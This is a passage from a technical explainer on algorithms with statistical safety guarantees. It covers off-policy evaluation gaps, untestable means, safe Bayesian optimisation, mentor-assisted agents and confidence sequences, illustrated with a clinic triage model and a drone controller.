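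Importance sampling does not reveal this problem. It reweights the actions that doctors took, so an action nobody took contributes nothing to the average. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) show in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the estimate is off by exactly the expected reward of the missing actions, and that more data does not change this error.

In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, so counting a missing action as zero assumes the best possible result. A good policy has an average reward of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose 60% of the bad policy's choices are actions that the old system never took, and that each would earn −1. The estimate leaves out the −0.6 they contribute to the average, so the bad policy appears to earn −0.1, the same as the good one, and the algorithm may choose it even with infinite data.

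The same thing happens if the average measures harm. An action that nobody has taken adds no harm to the estimate, so U is too low and the safety guarantee fails. An algorithm that ignores the actions missing from the data may return a dangerous policy, while one that accounts for them keeps abstaining however much data it gets.

The clinic could consider only policies that never take untried actions. But Sachdeva and colleagues point out that if the best action for some patients was never logged, none of these policies can choose it. If every acceptable policy needs an untried action, no acceptable policy remains. The researchers also consider estimating the missing rewards from similar cases, and limiting how often a policy may take untried actions. The limit was particularly effective in their experiments.

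Another approach is to calculate the best and worst possible outcomes of the actions missing from the data. Suppose the clinic allows a policy to harm at most 10% of patients, and the parts of the policy that doctors have tried harm 4% of all patients. If nothing is known about the drug's effect on the remaining fifth of patients, the total harmed could be anywhere from 4% to 24%, so the policy can never pass. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) narrow such ranges by assuming that outcomes vary smoothly between similar cases.

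Suppose the drug harms 5% of patients aged 80, and that this rate rises by at most one point with each year of age. If the older patients are spread evenly between 80 and 90, the drug harms at most 10% of them on average. That adds at most two points, bringing the total to at most 6%, so the policy can pass. However, the records contain no evidence for the assumption above age 80, where the clinic needs it. *DOLCE* (2025) describes another option, evaluating a different policy that stays within the range of the data. This may be useful, but it does not show whether the original policy was safe.

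A small trial among patients over 80 would tell the clinic more than any number of additional old records.

### Harm without an upper limit

Safety tests with a full guarantee rely on limits such as the 100% maximum for a miss rate. Suppose the clinic instead measures the cost of complications, which has no such limit, and wants it to average at most $1,000 per patient. A policy under which every patient costs exactly $500 is safe. A second policy is the same except that one patient in a million costs $1 billion, which raises the average to about $1,500 and makes the policy unsafe.

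With 10,000 patients, there is a 99% chance that the expensive case does not appear, and then the two policies produce identical records. A valid test passes the unsafe policy in at most 5% of samples, so it can pass the safe one in at most about 5.05%. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the same argument applies with a rarer and more expensive case. Such a large bill may be implausible, but ruling it out requires assuming a maximum bill.

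The general theorem comes from Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. It applies to any set of distributions with finite means in which every number is the mean of at least one distribution and any mixture of two distributions is also in the set. If a test of whether the mean has a particular value raises a false alarm with probability at most α, then its power is at most α against every alternative, so it does no better than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, note that this also applies to one-sided tests, such as a test of whether harm is below a limit.

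In Genin and Kelly's terms, "the average cost is below $1,000" is not open, because adding a sufficiently rare disaster changes the population very little but changes the average a great deal. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) traces the result to the fact that every distribution has others arbitrarily close to it with any given mean. Collecting data until the answer looks clear does not help either, because the theorem covers procedures that decide after each observation whether to continue, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*.

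Student's t-test does return solutions here, but it is unsafe. As with the tumour classifier, it adds no allowance when every score in the sample is the same, so it passes the unsafe policy 99% of the time.

A limit on one side is enough for some purposes. Zhu and Duchi study quantities that cannot be negative but have no maximum, and their tests can show that the mean is above a given value. With such a test, the clinic could confirm that its average cost is too high but never that it is low enough. A safety test for a benefit needs only a lower bound on the mean, which is why Thomas and colleagues could cap importance-weighted scores in their policy work.

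If an insurance contract caps the cost at $1 million per patient, a large enough sample solves the problem. With a margin of $500, Hoeffding's bound needs about 6 million patients. An empirical Bernstein bound needs about 17,000 if every patient in the sample costs $500. The clinic could also choose another measure, such as the share of patients who cost more than $10,000. Weber and colleagues describe versions of THEIA that constrain the median. Both measures can be tested because neither depends on how large the rarest losses are, but for the same reason neither reflects the size of a catastrophic loss.

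### A search that misses the safe models

The consistency proofs assume that the search succeeds, but RobinHood and THEIA search by improving the score step by step and can get stuck.

Suppose the clinic's model has one adjustable setting, between 0 and 100. Over most of the range, moving towards 30 lowers the miss rate, but never below 12%. The rate dips to 5% in a narrow region near 80, but a search reaches that region only if it starts within a particular 1% of the range. A search that starts at 20 always ends at 30. More data makes the estimate of the 12% miss rate at 30 more precise, so the safety test rejects that setting more reliably.

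Starting the search at ten random points and keeping the best result would find the dip in about 10% of runs. The return rate would level off at about 10%, however many records the clinic had. About 300 starting points would raise it to 95%. For the rate to approach 1, the amount of searching has to increase with the data, a condition that a consistency theorem about the data alone doesn't include.

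### Records from a different population

All of these guarantees apply to the population that the records came from. Suppose the clinic trains on records from a specialist hospital, where half of the urgent patients have unusual symptoms. A model misses 3% of ordinary urgent cases and 20% of unusual ones, so its miss rate at the hospital is 11.5%. At the clinic, only a tenth of urgent cases are unusual, so the model would miss 4.7%. The safety test will still reject the model, and adding more hospital records will make it more likely to do so.

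If the records came from the clinic and the model were for the hospital, the algorithm would return the model almost every time, even though it would be unsafe there. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues warn in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022) that fairness guarantees often become invalid when the shares of different groups change after training. Their "Shifty" algorithms provide guarantees that hold under such changes, without needing data from where the model will be used.

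Protection of this kind can itself cause permanent abstention. If the model had to be acceptable for any share of unusual cases up to 45%, its worst-case miss rate would be about 10.7%. The algorithm would then have to reject the model, even for a clinic where the actual miss rate is 4.7%. A clinic that can measure its own share of unusual cases can avoid this problem by reweighting the hospital's records to match.

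### When no acceptable model exists

If Model D is the only option, abstaining is correct at any sample size. The clinic would do better to look for other models or reconsider its limit than to gather more data. But it gets the same NSF as a clinic that has a good model but too few records.

The clinic can avoid some of this ambiguity. "Every model on the list misses more than 10%" is an open hypothesis if the list is finite, so data can confirm it. To test it, the clinic can check whether a lower bound on each model's miss rate is above 10%. Model D's 84 misses in 700 urgent cases are just enough to pass this check, because a model that misses 10% or less would have at least that many in under 5% of samples.

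With several models, each test can use the full 5%, because the conclusion that no model is acceptable is wrong only if a test has wrongly rejected an acceptable model. An algorithm could then have three outputs: a model, "no acceptable model on this list", and "not enough evidence". If none of the models were acceptable, the third answer would become rare as the records accumulated. If the best model were exactly at the limit, the third answer would remain the usual one however many records there were.

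An algorithm that abstains can also report how close it came to certifying a solution. The method in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) searches for safe control inputs within a fixed number of attempts. If it certifies none, it returns the candidate with the smallest bound on risk, along with that bound and a failure flag. A clinic whose smallest bound on the miss rate was 10.4% would have more reason to collect more records than one whose smallest bound was 16%.

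Other checks can help to identify the remaining causes, though few are conclusive.

| Possible cause of NSF | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Too few records | The bound keeps falling as records accumulate |
| No margin | The bound approaches the limit but does not pass it |
| Memorised answers | The candidate does far better on D₁ than on D₂ |
| Missing coverage | The new policy takes actions that the old one never took |
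| Unlimited harm | The measure of harm has no known maximum |
| Failed search | Other starting points lead to better candidates |
| Different population | Current patients differ from those in the records |
| No acceptable model | The lower bound for every model is above the limit |

A model with no margin and one with a tiny margin will look alike at any sample size the clinic can reach. The last check works only for some sets of models. If the clinic had only memorising rules, none would be acceptable, yet some rule would look perfect on any sample, so the lower bounds could never rule them all out. *Testing the Solvability of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (2025) finds a similar obstacle in the much simpler problem of testing whether any solution satisfies a set of linear constraints estimated from data. In one family of such problems, every test that keeps its false alarm rate below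 a fixed level across the whole family performs no better than one that ignores the data.

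## Does the method find the best safe solution, or only an acceptable one?

If an algorithm returns a model, the clinic will want to know how good that model is. Returning any solution is easy, because an algorithm without a safety test always does, even if the solution is Model D. Returning a safe solution is harder, and returning one nearly as useful as the best safe solution is harder still.

The consistency theorem that Metevier and colleagues proved in 2019 covers whether their algorithm, RobinHood, returns a safe solution, not how useful that solution is. If RobinHood picked the model with the lowest estimated reward instead of the highest among those it expects to pass the safety test, it would still be safe, and essentially the same proof would show that it was still consistent. But it would give the clinic Model A, which saves $20,000 a year, when Model B would save $30,000.

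To state the more ambitious goal, let r* be the highest true reward of any solution with a positive margin. An algorithm approaches the best safe solution if, for every tolerance η > 0,

Pr(a(Dₙ) ≠ NSF, g(a(Dₙ)) ≤ 0 and r(a(Dₙ)) ≥ r* − η) → 1 as n → ∞

The definition of r* leaves out solutions exactly at the limit, such as Model C, because no algorithm that guarantees safety for every population can return them reliably. For the clinic's four models, r* is therefore Model B's $30,000.

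### From Model A to Model B

RobinHood does get to Model B, but only after a long period of returning Model A. During candidate selection it doubles the test's allowance and also requires a margin of ξ. With the t-bound, δ at 5% and ξ at one percentage point, a model whose observed miss rate equals its true one qualifies if

miss rate + 2 × 1.645 × s / √m ≤ 9%

where m is the number of urgent cases in D₂ and s is the standard deviation of the scores. Model A qualifies from about 320 cases and Model B from about 8,000. Samples vary, so the switch is gradual. The table assumes that 40% of the data is in D₁.

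| Urgent cases in D₂ | Share of samples in which Model B is the candidate |
|---|---|
| 700 | 6% |
| 4,000 | 23% |
| 8,000 | 50% |
| 16,000 | 86% |
| 32,000 | over 99% |

Until the switch, caution costs the clinic $10,000 a year. The clinic is no less likely to get a model, so the loss would not show up in the return rate.

The constant ξ causes a different loss, which more data does not remove. Suppose the clinic also has a Model E, which saves $33,000 and misses 9.5% of urgent cases, half a percentage point below the limit. As the data grow, its predicted bound approaches 9.5%, but selection requires a bound at least a full point below the limit. RobinHood will therefore keep returning Model B however many records the clinic collects.

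A designer can avoid this by letting ξ shrink. One choice is ξ = 0.1 / m^(1/4), which is one percentage point at 10,000 cases and half a point at 160,000. Selection also adds its own allowance, so Model E becomes the usual candidate only at about 540,000 cases. This ξ shrinks more slowly than the test's allowance, so the algorithm remains consistent. However, the algorithm is more cautious when data is scarce, since ξ is almost two points at 700 cases.

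In the earlier threshold example, a fixed ξ held the miss rate near 9%. If ξ shrinks instead, the miss rate can approach 10%, and the savings approach the maximum the limit allows.

### Pessimism about stored data

RobinHood allows for uncertainty in its estimate of the constraint but not in its estimate of the reward. This can lead to errors when the records contain many examples of some actions and few of others.

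Suppose doctors have given one treatment to 1,000 patients, and it works for 70% of them. They have also tried nine other treatments on four patients each, and each of these works half the time. In about 97% of samples, at least one of the nine works for three or four of its patients. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest observed success rate will therefore almost always pick a worse one.

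*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) studies this problem for algorithms that learn from stored data and cannot run new experiments. It proposes ranking the options by a lower bound on their value, which here is the estimate minus an allowance for error. If we allow a 5% chance that any of the ten estimates is off by more than its allowance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 5.5 percentage points for the common treatment and 86.5 points for the others. The common treatment's lower bound is then about 64.5%. A rare treatment that worked for all four patients has a lower bound of 13.5%, so the algorithm no longer picks it.

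For a single decision, the proof fits on one line. Let v(a) be the true value of option a, v̂(a) its estimate and Γ(a) the allowance. If every estimate is within its allowance, the chosen option â and the best option a* satisfy

v(â) ≥ v̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ v̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ v(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The middle step holds because â has the highest lower bound. The shortfall is therefore at most 2Γ(a*), or 11 points in the example. This limit depends only on the uncertainty about a*, so it holds however little the clinic knows about bad treatments.

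Jin and colleagues extend this to sequences of H decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last decision and subtracts an allowance from the estimated value of each action in each situation. With high probability, the shortfall of the resulting policy is at most

2 × (the sum of Γ over the H decisions, averaged over the path that the best policy would take)

If the records cover that path well, the shortfall shrinks to zero as more are collected. Jin and colleagues prove that when rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded sequences, so halving it takes four times as much data. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better on these problems. Their upper and lower limits on the shortfall differ only by factors that depend on the number of features and decisions.

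Earlier theorems typically required the records to cover every situation and action, but Jin and colleagues require only that the records come from the process in which the learned policy will operate. If the records are medical, for example, the doctors may have changed how they treated patients while the data were being collected.

But the bound guarantees little if the records don't cover what the best policy would do. Suppose one of the nine rare treatments works for 90% of patients. The pessimistic algorithm will still choose the common treatment, whose success rate is 20 points lower, and will keep doing so unless doctors use the better one more often. An algorithm that certifies safety would keep abstaining here, while the pessimistic one returns its best guess.

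The proof for a single decision also works if a* is any option, not just the best one. The chosen treatment is therefore at most 2Γ worse than the one doctors use most, and Γ is small for that treatment. This is weaker than a safety guarantee, but it limits how much the clinic can lose by switching.

Data can also cover the best path well without showing where harm begins. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, consider robots whose operators stop them just before a collision. The records then contain no collisions, and the last recorded position looks safe even though the robot was moving too fast to stop by itself. Their method uses a language model to turn a written description of the constraint into a deliberately strict measure of harm, then simulates the missing accidents. Policies trained this way broke the constraint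 less often in simulated tasks. The theoretical guarantee depends on the learned simulator's accuracy.

### What it costs to be both safe and nearly optimal

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) shows how much data an algorithm needs to satisfy a constraint and come within ε of the best reward. It considers decision problems with S situations and A actions, where a policy must keep a long-run total at or above a limit b. The algorithm can query a simulator for the result of any action in any situation, so missing coverage is not an issue.

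The answer depends on whether the algorithm may break the constraint slightly. If the final policy may miss the limit by up to ε, the number of queries needed is about

S × A × log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

Here γ is a discount factor below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the planning horizon in steps. Adding the constraint barely increases the number of queries needed to solve the problem.

If the final policy must satisfy the constraint exactly, the number rises to about

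S × A × log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²)

where ζ is the margin of the safest policy. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Dividing the second number by the first gives the price of strictness, which is the square of the largest possible margin divided by ζ. If ζ is a tenth of its largest possible value, strict safety takes about 100 times as much data.

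The margin of the *safest* policy matters even though the algorithm is looking for the best one. The best policy usually lies at the safety limit, and an algorithm can move away from that limit by mixing in some of the safest policy.

The clinic could do this by assigning patients to models at random. Model C saves $35,000 but has no margin. Using Model A for 2% of patients and Model C for the rest would lower the savings by $300 and create a margin of 0.1 percentage points. The clinic would then need to know the miss rate to within about 0.1 points. If the safest model instead missed 9% of urgent cases and still saved $20,000, giving up the same $300 would create a margin of only 0.02 points. Checking that margin would require five times the precision, and so 25 times as many cases.

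The algorithm by Vaswani and colleagues tightens the limit by an amount proportional to ε(1 − γ)ζ, then solves the tightened problem on the estimated model. The tightening serves the same purpose as RobinHood's ξ, but it shrinks as the user asks for a better policy, so it does not permanently exclude good solutions. The user doesn't need to know ζ, because the algorithm can estimate it to within a factor of two with additional queries.

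However, the theorem assumes that ζ is positive and that the algorithm makes enough queries. A Seldonian safety test makes neither assumption.

Later work finds the same dependence on the margin in other settings. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) tightens several limits at once and assumes that some policy satisfies all of them by a margin. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) considers policies that run indefinitely and finds that the data required again grows as 1/(ε²ζ²).

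*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies a learner that has no simulator and must act to get its data, in episodes of H steps. The data requirement is about SAH³/ε² if small violations are acceptable and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if they are not. Learning by acting is therefore about as hard as learning from a simulator, at least for the final policy.

### Exploring from a safe starting point

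A robot that learns by acting may also have to be safe while it learns. The clinic can test Model D on old records without harming anyone, but the only way to find out whether a controller will crash a drone is to fly the drone with it.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from at least one setting that the user knows to be safe. It assumes that similar settings behave similarly, so each test also gives information about nearby settings. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which uses SafeOpt to tune drones, the algorithm considers only settings it can already show to be safe. Among those that might be the best so far or might enlarge the safe set, it tests whichever is most uncertain.

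Suppose a drone's controller has a single setting, and the drone must not touch a wall. Changing the setting by one unit changes the drone's clearance from the wall by at most one metre. The user knows that setting 2 is safe. A negative clearance in the table means a crash.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance (metres) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
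| Speed score | 10 | 25 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 45 | 70 | 90 |

A flight at setting 2 has a clearance of one metre, so every setting from 1 to 3 must be safe. A flight at 3 has two metres, which extends the safe range to 5. At 5 the clearance is zero, so the algorithm cannot extend the range any further. It chooses setting 4, with a score of 50, and never tries setting 8, which is safe and scores 90.

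More flights would not help, because even perfect knowledge of settings 1 to 5 would not show whether setting 8 is safe. If the user had known from the start that setting 7 was also safe, the algorithm would have found setting 8 quickly.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several constraints and proves that it comes within ε of the best value in the "safely reachable set". This set contains everything that the algorithm could certify, step by step, from its starting point. To certify a new setting, the algorithm needs a tested setting z that satisfies

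clearance(z) − ε ≥ L × (distance from z to the new setting)

where L is the fastest rate at which the clearance can change. The best setting can therefore be out of reach even if no setting in between is unsafe. If the clearance narrows to less than ε on the way, the algorithm stops there. A small margin is an obstacle here too, but it now affects the settings along the route as well as the final one.

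Later methods keep this kind of guarantee. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) chooses its tests differently, but also measures success against the best point in the largest set it can reach safely. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles other kinds of measurement noise. It also proves near-optimality within the reachable set, but its guarantee of getting there in finite time requires a limit on how fast the confidence intervals widen, which the paper does not establish in general.

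*GoSafe* (2021) enlarges the reachable set by trying controllers that it has not certified. It monitors the robot during each experiment and switches to a safe controller before the robot gets into a state from which it might not recover. The search can therefore cross an unsafe gap to a separate safe region, but it finds the best controller overall only if that controller lies in the enlarged set.

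### When some mistakes are permanent

Some researchers set a stricter goal than finding a reachable optimum. They want an agent to be "asymptotically optimal", meaning that its performance approaches that of the best policy in every environment a computer could simulate. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this goal is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent.

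The proof first shows that such an agent has to keep trying every action. Suppose it presses a button a thousand times with bad results and then gives up on it for good. In some possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, the next press would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent would never get that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. To be optimal in every environment, it has to keep pressing the button in all of them.

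If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, repeated attempts will eventually destroy it, unless it loses the ability to make them. With a 1% risk per attempt, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that, with probability 1, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated".

The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the highest possible reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents whose performance approaches the optimum only on average over time.

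An agent can also be optimal in this sense after a disaster, because the definition compares it with the best policy available from its current position. *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that once an agent is in a trap with no exit, every policy counts as asymptotically optimal.

One option is to accept that the agent may never find the best policy. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 forever after that. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. An agent that maximises its expected reward then stops trying, even though it may be giving up a much higher reward.

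Consistency in the clinic's sense avoids this conflict because the clinic can look for an acceptable model in old records. The danger comes from having to try every option that might be better in order to rule it out.

### Learning from a mentor

An agent can also let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which sometimes hands control to a mentor (a person or an existing system), and does so more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control tends to zero, and that in the long run the agent collects at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. The proof relies on the agent having only a finite amount to learn, given its initial beliefs.

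One experiment tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden rewards and permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. But Mentee has no overall safety guarantee, because it can still misjudge a situation when it acts on its own.

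*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds such a guarantee. Its agent keeps a list of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each. It then takes enough of the most probable models to cover a share β of the total probability, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result among them. The agent hands control to a mentor when it judges that the mentor might do much better, or when every option looks worthless in the worst case.

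This agent also does at least as well as its mentor in the long run and asks for help less and less often. In addition, for any event E that has never happened, the probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the initial probability of the true model, and c is a positive constant that depends on E. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it.

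A pessimistic model can match the true one until E happens and then predict zero reward forever. Before E, both models predict the same observations, so no data can distinguish them. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the pessimistic model among those it considers, and causing E looks worthless.

The required β can be very close to 100%. If w is 1 in 1,000 and c is 1 in 100, keeping the risk below 5% requires a β of 99.99995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

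The guarantee also requires that the agent's lists include the true model and the mentor's policy, and that E is not too complex for the agent's models to represent. Running the agent exactly is impractical except with very simple sets of models. The performance results hold only in the limit and don't specify how many steps are needed. They compare the agent with its mentor, not with the best policy, although the agent can surpass the mentor. In one example, the reward is 1 for heads and ½ for tails. The mentor flips a fair coin, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

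Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give rates as well as limits. At each of T steps, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving all T steps. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's.

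An agent that makes a thousand mistakes in a million steps would be acceptable under ordinary theories of learning, because its error rate is only one in a thousand. But if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the agent will almost certainly not survive. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret to approach zero, along with the share of steps at which the agent asks for help.

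In general, an agent cannot guarantee low regret if the share of steps on which it asks its mentor questions tends to zero. Its worst-case regret then provably tends to 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, and the right action in one section gives no information about the others. The agent asks too few questions to cover them all, so it has to guess in most of them, and the small risks add up to near-certain catastrophe.

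The goal becomes achievable under two further conditions. First, the mentor's policy must come from a known family that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not catastrophic. For some families, the inputs must also be somewhat random, so that an adversary can't choose each one exactly. Second, advice for one input must be nearly as good for similar inputs, a property called "local generalization". If two inputs are a distance d apart, using the advice for one on the other lowers the probability of survival by at most L × d, for some constant L.

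The algorithm mostly follows the policy that best matches the mentor's past answers, asks at random now and then, and always asks if the current input is far from every earlier one where the mentor chose the action it is about to take. Matching the mentor keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar inputs keeps each one cheap. If n numbers describe each input, then apart from constants and logarithms,

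regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1))

share of steps with questions ≈ T^(−1/(4n+2))

Both tend to zero, but the speed depends heavily on n, which is how many numbers each input contains. With n = 1, the formula gives a question rate of about 10% of steps after a million steps. With n = 10, the rate is 72%, and reaching 10% would take 10^42 steps.

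## Can one collect more data and try again after "No Solution Found"?

The safety guarantee covers a single run of the algorithm. It does not cover a clinic that responds to No Solution Found (NSF) by collecting more records and rerunning the algorithm until it returns a model, even though a consistency proof suggests this plan. Each rerun is another chance for an unsafe model to pass by luck, and the clinic stops at the first model that passes.

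### How the risk adds up

Suppose every try uses entirely new records and a test with δ at 5%. The unsafe model most likely to get through is one whose miss rate is just over 10%, which can pass in up to 5% of samples. The chance that it passes at least once in ten tries is then

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If each try has an independent 5% chance of passing an unsafe solution, it is more likely than not that one will have passed by the fourteenth try. In their 2019 supplement, Thomas and colleagues give the general limit on this risk over k runs as min(1, kδ), where δ is the limit for a single run. With δ at 5%, the limit for ten runs is 50%. New test data keeps the risk of each try at 5%, but the total risk still grows with more tries.

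How much harm retrying does depends on the test. With 700 cases, a test based on Hoeffding's bound passes such a model about once in 200,000 samples, so ten tries would hardly matter. Retrying does the most harm with tests that use data most efficiently, because their actual error rate on each try is close to δ.

The clinic could instead add each batch to its old test records and test the model on all of them. The tests then share data, so the risk grows more slowly. Ten t-tests, one after every 700 cases up to 7,000, would pass a model just over the limit in about 17% of runs. With more tests, however, the risk can still climb toward 100%.

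To see why, take a model that misses exactly 10% of urgent cases. After n cases it has missed about n/10, give or take roughly 0.3√n. The t-test passes it if the count is below n/10 by at least 1.645 × 0.3√n. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far such a count strays if one watches it forever. With probability 1, it falls short of n/10 again and again by nearly

0.3 √(2n ln ln n)

The factor √(2 ln ln n) is about 2.1 at ten thousand cases and 2.5 at a billion. It grows slowly but without limit, so it eventually exceeds any fixed multiple a test might use, and the model passes.

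If the clinic waits until it has a hundred times as many records before testing again, 99% of them are new, so the new test is nearly independent of the last one and has a 5% chance of passing. If the clinic keeps doing this indefinitely, it will almost certainly pass eventually.

A model exactly at the 10% limit is acceptable, so returning it does no harm. But a model that misses 10.0001% of cases gives almost the same test results over an enormous number of cases. The closer an unsafe model is to the limit, the closer its chance of eventually passing is to 100%, so repeating 5% tests indefinitely gives no guarantee against returning an unsafe model.

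Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, described an unscrupulous experimenter who exploits this by sampling until the result looks significant. He added that this can happen without any intent to deceive, since the experimenter and the statistician are often the same person. In his example the test has a 0.1% error rate, and √(2 ln ln n) exceeds the threshold only after about 10^51 observations, so a strict test can take a very long time to produce a false positive, while looser tests produce one sooner. Companies that compare two versions of a web page often watch the results continuously with methods meant for a fixed sample. According to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), this substantially inflates the false positive rate.

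### Dividing the tolerance over the tries

One repair is to give each try only part of δ. If the clinic knew that it would try at most ten times, it could use δ/10 each time. If it doesn't want to set a maximum, it can use

δₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

at try k. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the tolerances for infinitely many tries add up to exactly δ.

The amount of data needed rises slowly because it depends on the tolerance only through its logarithm. The table shows how many test cases Model B, with its 8% miss rate, needs for a 50% chance of passing with Hoeffding's bound.

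| Try | Tolerance | Cases needed | Compared with a single test at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 4,611 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 0.83% | 5,984 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 0.17% | 7,996 | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 0.045% | 9,620 | 2.6 times |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 15,270 | 4.1 times |

The amount of data must keep growing, though. If the clinic used a new batch of 700 cases for each try and discarded the old ones, the test would become stricter while the amount of evidence stayed the same. From the 245th try on, the test, which uses Hoeffding's bound, would reject even a model that missed nothing.

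With δ divided in this way, the clinic can test each candidate on all its test records so far, including those from earlier tries, provided that candidate selection never uses them. Each test is then valid at its own tolerance, and the total risk is at most the sum of these tolerances. A convenient schedule is to try again whenever the number of test cases has doubled. Starting at 100 cases, the clinic would usually accept Model B at the eighth try, with 12,800 cases.

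### Bounds that hold at every sample size

The other repair is to replace the upper bound with a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that are all correct at once. An ordinary bound Uₙ satisfies Pr(g(θ) ≤ Uₙ) ≥ 1 − δ for each n separately. A *confidence sequence* satisfies

Pr(g(θ) ≤ Uₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

The clinic can now check the bound after every patient and return the model as soon as Uₙ ≤ 0. It returns an unsafe model only if the bound fails at that moment, and the probability that the bound ever fails is at most δ. The clinic may also stop for any other reason, such as running out of money, without weakening the guarantee.

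Dividing δ over every possible sample size gives a simple confidence sequence, but with Hoeffding's bound, Model B would then need about 29,500 cases instead of 3,745. Betting requires far fewer cases. If a model is unsafe, the stake in the earlier betting example has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing from 1 to 20. This limit holds however long the game lasts, because a fair or losing game cannot raise the player's average holdings above 1. The clinic can therefore check the stake after every case and accept the model as soon as the stake reaches 20.

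A confidence sequence applies to a single model, so if the clinic's algorithm picks a new candidate as more training records arrive, that candidate needs its own sequence and its own share of δ.

### Tests of power one

Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967, along with a related idea that Robbins later developed with David Siegmund. Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*, recounts this work, which he joined as Siegmund's student. The idea was to let a test run until there is enough evidence against a hypothesis, and otherwise never stop. A *test of power one* meets two conditions:

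Pr(the test ever stops) ≤ α, if the hypothesis is true

Pr(the test ever stops) = 1, if the hypothesis is false

For the clinic, the hypothesis is "this model is unsafe", α is δ, and stopping means returning the model. The first condition then guarantees safety for the entire loop, and the second means that the model is eventually returned. Both can hold because chance fluctuations grow more slowly than the evidence. Darling and Robbins used a threshold that grows like √(2n ln ln n), just enough to contain the fluctuations of a model at the limit. If a model has a margin, its misses fall below the limit by an amount proportional to n. After 10,000 cases, Model B has missed about 200 fewer than the limit allows, while 0.3√(2n ln ln n) is about 63.

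A single fixed bet doesn't have power one for every acceptable model. Bets designed for an 8% miss rate, for example, would lose money on an acceptable model that misses 9.5%. Robbins and Siegmund solved this by mixing, which in betting terms means that the player divides the opening stake among many strategies, each suited to a different miss rate, and counts the combined winnings. If half the stake goes on the 8% strategy, that half has to multiply by 40 to reach 20 by itself, which takes Model B about 1,560 cases instead of 1,265. Robbins and Siegmund also proposed adjusting the bets to an estimate from the earlier observations.

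Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove how little data such a test can use. If the hypothesis is false, the average number of observations is at least

ln(1/α) / KL

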